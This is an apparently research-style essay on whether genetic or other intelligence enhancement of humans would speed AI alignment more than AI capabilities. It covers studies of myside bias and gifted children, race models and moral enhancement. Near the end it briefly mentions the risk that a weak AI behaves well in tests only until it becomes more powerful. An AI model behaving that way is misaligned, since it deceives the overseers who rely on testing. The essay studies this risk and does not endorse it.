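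The number of failed replications depends partly on what counts as the effect. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, say they reproduced the effect with 746 Western Europeans and questions about immigration, but they found no greater polarisation among the most numerate. Stagnaro and colleagues list that study as a failure. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no political bias in how 1,114 people read tables about COVID-19.

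The evidence that intelligence makes people more biased is now weak. But the large American study also gives little support to the view that intelligence reduces bias, because numerate people were as biased as everyone else across the five topics. They made fewer mistakes than others, but still made more when the right answer was unwelcome than when it was welcome.

### When it is reasonable to doubt unwelcome evidence

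Some of what looks like myside bias may be good reasoning. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure, for good reasons, that her safety method works. She then runs a test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the method works, and the result is negative. The chance that her method works and the test is wrong was 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that her method is faulty and the test is right was 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. So the chance that the method works is still 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

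She is right to think the test is probably wrong. A colleague who started at 50% should be 80% sure the test is correct. An experimenter who asked both to rate the test would see a large difference and might call her biased, even though both reasoned correctly.

Her confidence still has to fall from 90% to 69%. A second independent failure should bring it to 36% and a third to 12%. If she decides each time that the test was probably wrong and goes back to 90%, she will never find out that her method is faulty. Experiments in which people rate each piece of evidence only once can't distinguish this mistake from sound reasoning.

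Stanovich and Toplak take the point seriously and think it unclear whether most myside thinking is an error. If it isn't, that would help explain why intelligence doesn't reduce it, since intelligent people have no reason to give up a sensible habit. But earlier beliefs can't explain everything. Stagnaro and colleagues had asked people beforehand what they thought about the policy, and after adjusting for the answers they still found that people did 8 points better when the table suited their politics. The question was also only about what the table showed, and a person's opinion of gun control doesn't affect what fraction 223 is of 298.

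The defence works only if the starting belief rests on evidence. Stanovich and Toplak point out that people pick up many of their convictions in childhood, before they can examine them. Researchers form their views on alignment as adults, but nobody has built a superintelligent AI, so there is little evidence to justify being 90% sure that any method will work on one.

### Brilliant people with unfounded beliefs

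Many great scientists have defended bad ideas. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, thought that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, and he disputed both Mayo Clinic trials that found no benefit. Kary Mullis won a Nobel Prize for inventing a way to copy DNA and denied that HIV causes AIDS. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, argued late in life that smoking might not cause lung cancer, because the same genes could make people both smoke and fall ill. Few people alive could have made that case as well, but he was also a pipe smoker and a paid adviser to the tobacco industry.

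These cases prove that great ability doesn't prevent such errors, but we can't use them to estimate how common the errors are. More than 600 people have won Nobel Prizes in the sciences. Ten laureates with such beliefs would be less than 2% of them, while Stanovich and Toplak quote a figure of 25% for belief in astrology among the public. These figures don't show that laureates are a dozen times more sensible, because nobody has surveyed the other laureates, and a belief has to be fairly striking to get onto such a list. On the other hand, biographers search the opinions of famous scientists and ignore those of ordinary people. To compare the rates, somebody would have to ask the same questions of a random sample of each group.

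Stanovich and Toplak describe university faculties as full of able people who can't escape myside bias. That may be true, but it is also an impression.

### Does a clear danger overcome self-deception?

tsvibt accepts that people whose income depends on a belief are tempted to keep it, but he thinks, as described earlier, that self-deception gets harder the better a person understands the danger. He therefore expects that sufficiently intelligent AI developers would at some point see that they were building something that would kill them, and most of them don't want that.

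There is some evidence that presenting data more clearly reduces this bias. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people a table like Kahan's about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. People did better when the answer suited their ideology. When they saw the table again, an explanation of how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it a lot. People seem to find it harder to avoid an unwelcome answer when the table shows it directly.

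tsvibt needs more than that, however, because Gustafsson and colleagues did the first step of the calculation for their participants. He expects more intelligent people to make the danger clear to themselves. In that case numerate people should have been less biased in the American study, since they were better able to work out the percentages, and over the five topics they were not. The Finnish results fit his view better, because there the better reasoners did see through more of the bad arguments on their own side. None of these participants was in any danger, though, and none stood to lose a career.

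The danger from AI may stay abstract until it is too late to act, while a developer can clearly picture the cancer patients his AI will save. Stanovich and Toplak would expect the bias toward existing beliefs to be strongest where observation can't settle the question, and nobody can safely observe what a misaligned superintelligence would do. Understanding helps only if it is correct, and a developer may be sure that he understands better than others even when he is wrong.

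A direct test would compare people who have a stake in a conclusion with people who have none. Researchers would measure everyone's intelligence, then give some participants abstract evidence against the conclusion and others evidence that spells out every step of the mechanism. If tsvibt is right, the judgements of people with and without a stake should move closer together as the mechanism becomes clearer, and sooner among the more intelligent. An AI company could run a similar test by planting flaws in several teams' designs and comparing how many its engineers miss in their own team's work with how many they miss in another team's.

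tsvibt has a second argument, which doesn't require anyone to overcome his own bias. At present a developer can dismiss the people who warn him, because he is very clever and knows more about AI than they do. That would be harder if a large number of people were obviously more intelligent and better informed than he was, and almost all of them told him to stop. But it would work only if they agreed. If the enhanced people had careers and favourite theories of their own, some of them would probably be on his side, and he could quote them.

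## Does the benefit continue at the very top of the range?

Most of the people in these studies were students, volunteers or members of the public, but the argument for enhancement concerns people at least as able as the best living researchers. If intelligence stops improving judgement somewhere below that level, a smarter generation of researchers would have no better judgement than this one.

Muehlhauser doubted that rationality and philosophical skill keep improving predictably above an IQ of about 140, but he mentioned one encouraging sign, that atheism becomes more common as IQ rises past that level. A reader couldn't find this in the article he linked, which showed only that the most eminent scientists were less religious than other scientists. Muehlhauser replied that he had other evidence but that it would take many hours to explain. Eminent scientists may differ from their colleagues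 in age and field as well as IQ, and not everyone would accept atheism as a test of rationality, so the example is weak evidence that rationality keeps improving at the top of the range.

### Children who took a test for 17-year-olds

Psychologists know much more about what very able people achieve. In 1971 Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 people. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, describe how the study chose most of its participants. Children who scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test could take the SAT, a college entrance test, at the age of 12 or 13. Few had studied algebra, so they had to work out much of the mathematics for themselves. The SAT separated children who all got nearly everything right on tests for their own age.

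| Group | SAT score needed (mathematics or verbal) | Had a doctorate by about 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 390 or 370 | about 25% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 500 or 430 | over 30% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 700 or 630 | over 50% |

About 1% of Americans have a doctorate, which here includes degrees in law and medicine.

The three groups came from different years and different parts of the country, which might explain some of the gap. Lubinski, Benbow and Jonathan Wai therefore compared people within the first two groups. All were in the top 1% for mathematics, but the top quarter averaged 620 on the mathematics test and the bottom quarter 455. Twenty years later, the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in science and mathematics, more patents and more tenured posts at leading universities.

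Among 1,586 people in the top 1%, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication than others with the same highest degree. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) made this comparison in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* to check whether high scores simply got people into better graduate schools.

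*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on a single test in childhood with 586 former graduate students from America's best science, mathematics and engineering programmes. The two groups were about equally likely to hold tenured or tenure-track posts at the top 50 universities. But 27% of the former graduate students had patents, compared with 15% of the top scorers and about 1% of American adults. Choosing a technical career evidently matters a great deal too.

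Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, found similar results for 259 equally able children whom Duke University had identified. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% had patents.

The advantage of being in the top 1 in 10,000 rather than the top 1 in 100 looks smaller on some measures. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that 4.1% of the top 1 in 100 groups had earned tenure at a major research university. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports figures for two top 1 in 10,000 groups, 7.5% for Stanley's most able group and 4.3% for the Duke group. The more select groups were therefore at most about twice as likely to have tenure, although the people in the less select groups were about ten years older and had had longer to get it.

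Some of the advantage may also come from teaching. In summer courses run by Stanley's programme, children with SAT scores of 500 covered a year of school work in three weeks, and those with 700 covered at least twice as much. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) describes a study in which talented children who had more opportunities to learn science and mathematics later earned more doctorates and patents, even after some adjustment for mathematical ability.

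### Is there a threshold?

These results contradict the threshold hypothesis, the popular idea that extra intelligence stops helping people achieve more beyond a certain point, usually given as an IQ of 120 (Stewart-Williams, *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*). In a 2005 letter to *Science*, 79 scientists and university administrators wrote that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores have more successful scientific careers.

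Wai and Brown found little support for a threshold in research on creativity. Several of the studies that reported one were small, and their thresholds differed. Several larger studies found none. Even J. P. Guilford, the psychologist who made the idea popular, failed to find one. SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022), a list from the group that runs Stanley's study, lists the threshold hypothesis under "Falsified".

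Ability can easily appear to stop mattering above some threshold even when it still matters. Nearly all gifted people finish college, for example, so a study that measures only college completion leaves little difference for ability to explain. Lubinski and Benbow say a fair test needs a very hard exam, a large sample, a measure of rare accomplishments and enough years for people to achieve them. Their own studies meet these conditions, and they are right that achievement keeps rising with ability well into the top 1%. Ability is still far from sufficient, since most people in the top 1 in 10,000 have no patent.

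### Do abilities come apart at the top?

Charles Spearman, who proposed the idea of general intelligence, reported in the 1920s that scores on different mental tests correlate less among able people than among less able ones. Later researchers have often found the same, though the result depends on the tests and the statistical method. If this pattern holds at the top of the range, IQ is a weaker guide there to a person's other abilities, perhaps including the ability to reason without bias.

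Very gifted people have uneven abilities. Some children in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematics had verbal scores near the bottom of the top 1%. Lewis Terman, who began a study of gifted children in the 1920s, turned away two boys, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who later won Nobel Prizes in physics. Lubinski and Benbow blame his test, which relied heavily on verbal ability.

But unevenness alone doesn't prove that abilities are less correlated at the top. Suppose mathematical and verbal ability correlate at .70 at every level. People who are one in 10,000 in mathematics would then average only about one in 200 in verbal ability, because people chosen for an extreme score on one test tend to score closer to average on another.

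The same would happen with rationality. A one-in-10,000 score is an IQ of about 156. If Burgoyne and colleagues' estimated correlation of .54 held at that level, people with this IQ would average two standard deviations above the mean in rational thinking, a level about one person in 45 reaches. Another 15 IQ points would add about 8 points of rationality on an IQ-like scale. If the relationship flattened until each standard deviation of IQ added only 0.2 standard deviations of rationality, the same increase would add 3 points. Nobody has tested enough people at this level to tell which figure is closer.

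It matters which abilities enhancement raises. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010) reports that, among gifted adolescents, the level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and the pattern of their mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities predicts in which field. A treatment that mainly improved mathematical ability might produce many more excellent mathematicians but few more people who are good at judging whether an AI is safe.

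### Achievement and judgement

None of the studies of precocious children measured rational thinking or calibration in adulthood. They counted successes such as patents and published articles, which show that a person had at least one good idea, but not how many bad ideas the same person believed in. One Duke participant, who holds 43 patents, may have had 50 ideas and known which seven would fail, or had 500 and been equally enthusiastic about all of them.

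Suppose one researcher proposes 100 designs and is sure that all of them will work, but only ten do. Another proposes 20, of which eight would work, and rejects 11 of the 12 that would fail. The first researcher has more successes. But if someone had to pick a design at random from the ones a researcher endorsed, and could build it only once, it would work 10% of the time with the first researcher and 89% of the time (eight out of nine) with the second.

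Ordinary science can progress with the first kind of researcher because experiments reject the bad ideas. Wai and Brown point out that Einstein's theory of relativity counts as a scientific advance only because the evidence supported it. The studies of gifted children therefore give good evidence that people at the top of the range find more ideas that survive such tests. They don't show that these people could tell which ideas to trust when nobody can test them, which is the ability Yudkowsky and Soares most want from enhanced researchers.

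Psychologists could test this fairly cheaply. The study's directors planned to survey participants until age 65, and they could add a calibration test, some base-rate problems and a few flawed arguments for conclusions the participants like. With several hundred people from the top 1 in 10,000 and a few thousand from the top 1 in 100, the results would show whether judgement keeps improving along with achievement.

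### Why very high scores mean less

An IQ score is a rank. The publisher of a test gives it to a sample of people and works out where each number of right answers falls on the bell curve. In a sample of 2,000, only about three people would have an IQ above 145, and there is about a 6% chance that anyone would be above 160. The publisher has to guess what the highest scores mean by extending the curve beyond the people it has tested.

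Stanley avoided this by giving children a test for older students, though some of the most able 12-year-olds still scored at or near the maximum. By the end of high school, the top and bottom quarters of the top 1% both did so well on the SAT that their scores barely differed. Psychologists can't use the same method with adults, because there is no more advanced age group with its own test. They could write harder puzzles, but they would need a large number of exceptionally able people to take them in order to learn what the scores meant.

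Lubinski and Benbow write that IQs in the top 1% run from about 137 to over 200, which is more than a third of the whole range. On a bell curve, however, only about one in 300 people in the top 1% would have an IQ above 160. Many of the famous scores near 200 come from an old method that divided a child's mental age by their real age, so a six-year-old who did as well as an average 12-year-old scored 200. The method makes no sense for adults, since an average 60-year-old doesn't reason twice as well as an average 30-year-old.

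Luck also inflates the highest scores. If 90% of the variation in scores on a test reflects real differences, the true scores of people who score 160 average about 154. An organisation that hired only people with record scores would hire some who were unusually lucky on the day of the test.

### More people at levels already known

Enhancement could help without producing anyone cleverer than the cleverest people alive. Suppose everyone gained 5 IQ points. Everyone who used to be above 155 would now be above 160 on the old scale. Because scores follow a bell curve, far more people are above 155 than above 160, so the group above 160 would become much larger.

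| IQ on the old scale | People above it before | People above it after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 227,500 | 478,000 | 2.1 times |
| 145 | 13,500 | 38,300 | 2.8 times |
| 160 | 320 | 1,230 | 3.9 times |
| 175 | 3 | 15 | 5.3 times |

A change that nobody would notice in an ordinary classroom could therefore nearly quadruple the number of people above 160.

But this happens only if the most able gain as much as everyone else. Suppose the average again rose by 5 points, but mostly because the lowest scores improved, so the standard deviation shrank from 15 to 14. The number of people above 160 would rise by only about a third. If the standard deviation shrank to 13.5, the number would fall by about a quarter.

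A large gain for a few people can matter more than a small gain for everyone. If a randomly chosen tenth of the population gained 10 IQ points and nobody else gained any, the average would rise by only one point, but the number of people above 160 would more than double. If everyone gained one point instead, that number would rise by about a third.

The studies of gifted children are most relevant to this route, because people at these levels already exist and psychologists know roughly what they do. They publish more, invent more and earn more doctorates than others. A few of them may matter enormously. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* repeats an estimate that about 100 scientists saved over 5.5 billion lives with discoveries such as penicillin and the chlorination of water. (That gives each of them credit for every life saved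 since, though somebody else would probably have made most of these discoveries a few years later.)

If alignment is like other hard research problems, having four times as many people with IQs above 160 would help considerably, even though only some of them would work on it. But Dai argues that building an aligned AI may take a minimum level of intelligence. If that minimum is above the level of the best researchers alive, having four times as many people like them would help much less, because most would still fall short.

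### Beyond the best living researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind people "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or von Neumann. Nobody has observed such a person, so any prediction about them has to extend a trend beyond the data.

It is hard even to say where that trend should start. Dai put von Neumann's IQ at 180 or above. On a bell curve, about one person in 20 million reaches 180, so there should be around 400 such people alive today. Hardly anyone thinks that 400 living people match von Neumann. His IQ may have been higher than Dai's minimum, the bell curve may be inaccurate at that extreme, or he may have had abilities that IQ tests don't measure. If those other abilities made the difference, raising people's IQ to 180 would not produce another von Neumann, let alone someone better.

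The best reason to expect further benefits is that achievement shows no sign of levelling off as intelligence rises, at least in the range psychologists have been able to study. There is also no obvious reason why the most intelligent human so far should be the most intelligent possible. If intelligence depends on many small genetic differences, nobody has yet had close to all the favourable ones.

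However, besides expecting the trend to continue, Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people will at some point stop being systematically overconfident in difficult new fields. The most encouraging figure on calibration comes from Dawson's study of English pensioners, whose estimates of their own chances of survival were nearly 20% closer to the official tables for each standard deviation of IQ. If the average error is 18 percentage points and that trend continued indefinitely, the error would be about 7 points at an IQ of 160 and 5 points at 190. It wouldn't fall below one point until an IQ of about 295. Extending the trend so far is absurd, but the trend implies steady improvement, with no level at which people stop making serious mistakes.

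Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that each self-correction makes the next one easier, because someone who works out why she was rationalising can catch her next error sooner. If so, judgement might improve much faster beyond the present human range than within it. This is possible, but the people at the top of the present range show little sign of it. Einstein, for example, spent much of the last 30 years of his life on a unified theory of physics that never worked.

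Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that a group of enhanced researchers could still have bad incentives. They expect this to be manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. Going slowly would also make it possible to test each group of enhanced people by asking them to judge designs whose flaws other researchers already knew, and to state how confident they were. If their mistakes became much rarer with each step, that would be some evidence that the trend would continue for one more step. The tests could also show that they had only become better at defending their mistakes, before anyone relied on their judgement about a superintelligent AI.

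## Would it help safety more than it speeds up AI?

Even if enhancement works and more intelligent people have better judgement, some of them will still take jobs at companies trying to build more powerful AI, and they will be very good at those jobs. Enhancement could then hasten the danger it was meant to prevent.

tsvibt, who favours enhancement, collects the reasons to fear this in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He wrote the list to argue against himself and doesn't believe everything on it, but he admits that some of it gives him "real pause".

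### A race between two kinds of research

Suppose that, at the present pace, researchers will need *A* years to learn how to align a very powerful AI, and somebody will build a dangerous one in *C* years. If enhancement multiplies the speed of alignment research by *s* and the speed of AI research by *c*, these times become *A*/*s* and *C*/*c* years. Alignment then comes first only if *s*/*c* is greater than *A*/*C*.

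If *A* is 60 and *C* is 30, enhancement has to speed up alignment more than twice as much as it speeds up AI. Tripling both speeds isn't enough, because dangerous AI would arrive after 10 years and alignment after 20. That would cut the delay from 30 years to 10, but the shorter delay doesn't help if the AI kills everyone in year 10.

The required ratio also rises the longer enhancement takes. If enhanced people start work only after 20 years, alignment would still need 40 more years of work and dangerous AI only 10, so enhancement would have to speed up alignment more than four times as much as it speeds up dangerous AI.

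Building an aligned AI would probably take many of the same advances as building a dangerous one, as tsvibt points out. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, treats the first lethal AI as a hard deadline for alignment. It warns that even a small early advance can bring that deadline much closer, because progress in a new line of research tends to build on itself.

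Tripling both speeds could still do harm, even though it leaves the order unchanged, because some of the work that could prevent a disaster wouldn't speed up at all. Regulating AI requires explaining the danger to a great many people, time for them to take it in, and negotiations between governments. Most of the people involved are already alive and, in tsvibt's view, would get little enhancement. Suppose a treaty to stop dangerous AI takes 25 years. At the present pace it would arrive five years before dangerous AI, but if enhancement tripled the speed of AI research, it would arrive 15 years after.

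This is also a good answer to tsvibt's reversal test, in which he argued that the present level of human intelligence is unlikely to be the safest. Society has adapted its laws and institutions to the people it has now. If those people changed quickly, the institutions might not keep up, so it could be no coincidence that the present level is safer than a higher one.

### If present researchers have no chance

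The calculation changes if Dai is right that building an aligned AI takes a minimum level of intelligence, and if present researchers are below it. *A* is then infinite. Suppose enhanced researchers could build an aligned AI in eight years, but enhancement also tripled the speed of AI research, so that dangerous AI arrived in 10 years instead of 30. They would still finish two years before it arrived. An enhancement that helped both sides equally could therefore prevent an otherwise certain failure. But if the enhanced researchers needed 12 years, they would be too late, and humanity would also have lost 20 of its remaining 30 years.

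Nobody knows whether alignment is beyond present researchers, so the case for enhancement depends on how likely that is. Suppose enhancement raises the chance of success from 0 to 20% if alignment is beyond them, but lowers it from 40% to 30% if it isn't, by speeding up AI. With these invented numbers, enhancement is a good bet if there is more than a one in three chance that alignment is beyond present researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is very likely. Someone who expects ordinary experiments to solve most of the problem, as Barak does, could accept these numbers but put that chance below one in three, and so oppose enhancement.

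### Could only safety researchers have it?

The simplest way to speed up alignment more than AI is to enhance only the people who work on alignment. In the example, alignment would then take 20 years and dangerous AI would still take 30. But if everyone else got the same treatment after *L* years, dangerous AI would arrive after 10 + 2*L*/3 years, so alignment would come first only if the safety researchers had the treatment to themselves for more than 15 years.

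Muehlhauser thought it would be very hard to keep intelligence-enhancing technology from others. tsvibt agrees and thinks it would usually be wrong to try. He expects genetic methods to be the most practical way to raise intelligence a lot, and companies already help parents choose embryos with a lower risk of disease. If the same methods could also raise intelligence, people would have a strong claim to equal access. Nobody could reserve embryo selection for safety researchers, because nobody can know what career an embryo will go on to have. tsvibt therefore asks whether enhancement would still lower the risk from AI if everyone could have it, which he considers the stricter test.

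Gordon and Ragonese's *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* contains the closest published plan for restricted access, though the plan has a different purpose. It proposes enhancing a small group of researchers first and having them look for safe ways to make people more moral. Once such methods exist, anyone could have cognitive enhancement if they accepted moral enhancement first.

Gordon and Ragonese admit that one of the first researchers might be dangerous or the technology might leak. They think a small, carefully chosen group would include few people who want to destroy humanity, and they would use psychological tests to exclude such people. They accept the remaining risk because they think doing nothing is also dangerous.

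These tests would be less useful for alignment. Gordon and Ragonese want to screen out would-be mass murderers, not people with ordinary moral flaws. But an alignment researcher who leaves to build more powerful AI probably means well. He may think that his new employer is the most careful company in the industry, or that he can do more good by working there, so a psychologist would find nothing wrong with him.

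### Does AI research gain less from intelligence?

Enhancement might favour alignment even if everyone had it, because AI companies depend on more than clever people. tsvibt roughly divides AI research into two kinds, which he calls "Red" and "Blue". Red research tries ideas that already work on a much larger scale, which requires data centres and a great deal of money. Blue research looks for new ideas and needs little more than ordinary computers. More intelligent people couldn't build a power station much faster, so enhancement should speed up Red research less directly than Blue.

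Suppose that half the time needed to build dangerous AI is spent thinking and half is spent waiting for chips, electricity and training runs. Suppose also that thinking takes up 90% of the time in alignment research, and that enhancement speeds up only the thinking. The table shows the results for the same example, in which alignment takes 60 years at the present pace and dangerous AI takes 30. It also shows the results if thinking takes up only 70% of the time in alignment research.

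| How much faster people think | Dangerous AI arrives after | Alignment, if 90% is thinking | Alignment, if 70% is thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 20 years | 24 years | 32 years |
| 5 times | 18 years | 17 years | 26 years |
| 10 times | 17 years | 11 years | 22 years |

If alignment is mostly thinking, a large enough enhancement would let people solve it before anyone builds dangerous AI. But no enhancement is large enough if 30% of the work is waiting for experiments, because the waiting alone takes 18 years, and dangerous AI takes at most 18 years once people think five times as fast. People who expect alignment to take many rounds of experiments therefore have a second reason to doubt that enhancement would help.

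The table may also overstate how much enhancement would favour alignment. Enhancement would speed up Blue research a lot, and a new idea from Blue research might greatly reduce the number of chips that a dangerous AI needs. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because inspectors can find a data centre more easily than a few people working on a theory with laptops.

tsvibt also gives several reasons why alignment might benefit less from clever people than AI research does. AI researchers can usually test an idea on a real system. They can also combine ideas, so a new training method may improve many existing designs at once. Alignment researchers don't have a superintelligence to experiment on, and much of their progress is learning why a promising approach must fail. Each newcomer has to learn most of these reasons before she can contribute, so adding people helps less. Alignment may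 also depend more on patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, traits that IQ tests measure poorly.

tsvibt concludes that alignment gains most from extremely intelligent people, while AI companies can also use the merely bright. That isn't necessarily bad for alignment, because a small gain for everyone would increase the number of people above 160 by a larger factor than the number above 130. Alignment's pool of possible recruits could therefore grow faster than the AI companies' pool, although the companies would try to hire the people above 160 as well, and they would offer much better pay.

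### Which side would they join?

Most enhanced people would work on neither alignment nor AI, so whether enhancement helps safety more than it speeds up AI could depend on the choices of a fairly small number. Suppose 1,000 people now work on alignment and 10,000 on making AI more powerful, and each field's speed is proportional to its size. If 2,000 enhanced people joined the two fields in the same proportions, both would speed up by 18% and neither would gain on the other. For alignment's speed to double relative to AI's, about 1,170 of them would have to choose alignment. That is 58% of the newcomers, compared with 9% if they split as present researchers do.

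This target is not hopeless, because a small field is easy to double. But pay and status draw people toward building AI instead. Alignment research, regulation and the decision to stop building AI mostly benefit other people in the long run, and society pays poorly for that. tsvibt notes that talented people are still joining AI companies even though warnings about the technology are now common. Enhanced children would grow up with the same warnings and the same financial incentives.

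A commenter on tsvibt's list argued that the ability to see what matters most has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. At an IQ of 145, he would have millions of people above him, and hardly any of them are doing anything about the risk from AI, even now that everyone has heard of it. This is worrying, but it doesn't tell us whether enhancement would help safety more than it speeds up AI, because hardly any of those millions are building AI either. A better test would be whether the most intelligent people in AI safety and AI development are more inclined towards safety than their less intelligent colleagues.

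Smarter leaders of AI companies might see the danger and stop, as tsvibt hopes, but until they did, they would make faster progress. Today's leaders are already very able and still disagree about the danger, so a lack of intelligence is probably not the main reason.

Many companies would also have to stop. If ten companies each had an independent 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all ten would stop is only 11%. The few that carried on could hire the others' staff. The odds would be better if the leaders who changed their minds also helped pass a law that bound the rest, but that would depend on politics as much as on insight.

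### Would abundance make AI less tempting?

People usually justify building very powerful AI by its benefits, such as cures for diseases, longer lives and cheap energy. tsvibt argues that millions of enhanced people could provide much of this themselves. If human scientists were already curing cancer, the public would have less reason to accept the risks of very powerful AI, and AI companies would find it harder to justify taking them.

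He also expects a richer society to be saner. It could afford better schools for very clever children, who he thinks sometimes turn to AI because they were bullied or lonely and lost faith in other people. (He guesses this might explain 4% of AI careers, or 40%.) A richer society would also have more money to pay people to watch over AI companies, and more patience for long-term problems.

The argument about justification is better than the one about motives. Voters may feel that the world already has enough new medicines, but companies would still earn money from each new one they sold. Enhanced scientists would presumably also expect high salaries, which would give companies a reason to replace them with software. Wealth also pays for data centres. The richest countries now do most of the work on advanced AI, and there is little sign that prosperity has reduced their interest in it.

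Enhancement might make AI companies hurry. tsvibt worries that they would want to finish before enhanced people replaced or stopped them, and that a government might speed up its AI programme if a rival kept an enhancement technology to itself. Faster economic growth, which Muehlhauser suspected was bad for alignment, would add to the pressure to hurry.

tsvibt also hopes, as mentioned earlier, that AI developers would find it hard to dismiss warnings from a large number of obviously brilliant people. But the same influence would be dangerous if these people were wrong. His own list includes the possibility that the first enhanced people will form a close community, stop noticing one another's mistakes and persuade society to let them build AI.

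### Intelligence without better morals

Philosophers have argued for years about whether it is safe to make people more intelligent without also making them more moral. In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu claimed that doing great harm is much easier than doing equal good. They argued that science puts ever more destructive weapons within reach of small groups, and that among billions of people somebody will want to use them. In their view, more intelligent people would speed up science and so increase the danger until somebody also finds a way to make people more moral.

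Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defended the argument and recommended research on biological ways to improve people's morals, especially their altruism and sense of justice, which they think have a biological basis. They name AI among the technologies that could destroy life on Earth. Doing harm, they argue, is much easier than doing good. Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but hardly anyone will get the chance to save as many. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card.

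tsvibt starts from almost the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion, that extra intelligence should mostly help people who want good outcomes. Which conclusion follows depends on what people can already do. If they are already able to cause a disaster, greater intelligence adds little to the danger and may help to prevent it. If the disaster is just beyond their ability, a little more intelligence may be what makes it possible. With AI, the question is whether people of ordinary ability will soon build a dangerous system anyway. If they will, tsvibt's conclusion looks more plausible.

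The philosopher John Harris replied to the 2008 paper in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He gave examples of people who saved many lives in moments, such as the passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people. He also cited the vaccination campaign that eradicated smallpox. Persson and Savulescu answered that sudden rescues are rare because they require a threat that someone happens to be able to stop, and that the smallpox campaign took ten years and had to reach every country.

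Harris had two other objections that matter more for AI. One was that if cognitive enhancement has to wait for moral enhancement, people will die of diseases that more intelligent scientists might have cured, and nobody knows when moral enhancement will work, or whether it ever will. Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never asked for cognitive enhancement to be delayed. They had said that faster science was worse "in one respect", and they wanted enhanced scientists to help find ways to improve people's morals. Gordon and Ragonese still think the 2008 argument implies a delay, and they add that the delay would also hold up moral enhancement, which needs the same scientific progress.

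Harris's other objection was that incompetence can be as dangerous as malice. He cited the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots. Greater intelligence might prevent mistakes that better morals won't.

This fits AI better than the picture of a wicked minority with a terrible weapon. Few AI developers want to hurt anyone, and if they build a misaligned AI it will most likely be by mistake. But Persson and Savulescu also argue that people often know what is right and don't do it, and that greater intelligence can't cure weakness of will. That applies to a developer who thinks his work might kill everyone and carries on for the money. tsvibt makes a similar point about a three-year-old, who might be fairly harmless if he suddenly had the strength and self-control of an adult, but would be a disaster with only the strength.

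Adding moral enhancement wouldn't be easy, however. *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014) points out that the people who designed it would have the moral defects it was meant to correct. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, objects that it assumes a disputed account of what it means to act morally. Increasing empathy may also make people kinder to their own group but more vengeful towards outsiders, according to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*. An AI developer with more empathy might feel more strongly for the patients their system could cure, and so work faster.

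Adam Carter and Emma Gordon doubt that cognitive and moral enhancement can be separated so neatly. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), they argue that helping someone to think well partly involves helping her to acquire certain moral goods. Their argument may hold for good thinking in a broad sense, but it is less reassuring about a gene or drug chosen because it raises IQ scores.

### Are enhanced humans "pre-aligned"?

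Yudkowsky and Soares are less worried about motives. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI doesn't, because the most intelligent people have the same basic social feelings as everyone else. An enhanced researcher would also need only enough extra intelligence to solve alignment, so human kindness wouldn't have to survive in a mind a million times larger.

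This is a good reason to trust an enhanced human more than an AI of similar ability, but being more trustworthy than such an AI is a low standard. Ordinary human motives include ambition and loyalty to one's own group. People also behave well partly because others can catch and punish them, and someone much more intelligent than any police officer or auditor may be hard to catch.

Enhancement could also change people's values indirectly. tsvibt suggests that parents who are first to use a controversial technology may be unusually reckless, or unusually ambitious for their children. Enhanced children might grow up with little loyalty to society if other people feared or persecuted them. Someone who has always been cleverer than everyone around them may also stop listening to advice.

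Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab. Their proposed safeguards are altruistic researchers, gradual enhancement and a well-designed institution.

Choosing altruists is hard because a candidate may be kind and modest only until he has unusual powers, just as a weak AI may behave well in tests only until it becomes more powerful. The comparison isn't exact, since people have thousands of years of experience with one another, and most kindness is not an act. But many leaders have seemed decent until they gained power.

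Even a good selection process would let through some researchers who would seize power given the chance. If one in 200 of those selected would do so, a team of 100 would have a 39% chance of including at least one. The institution therefore has to be safe even with such a person inside it. It could require several people to approve every important step, let outsiders inspect the work, and put someone other than the researchers in control of the computers. These measures would slow the work and might fail if the enhanced people could outwit the inspectors.

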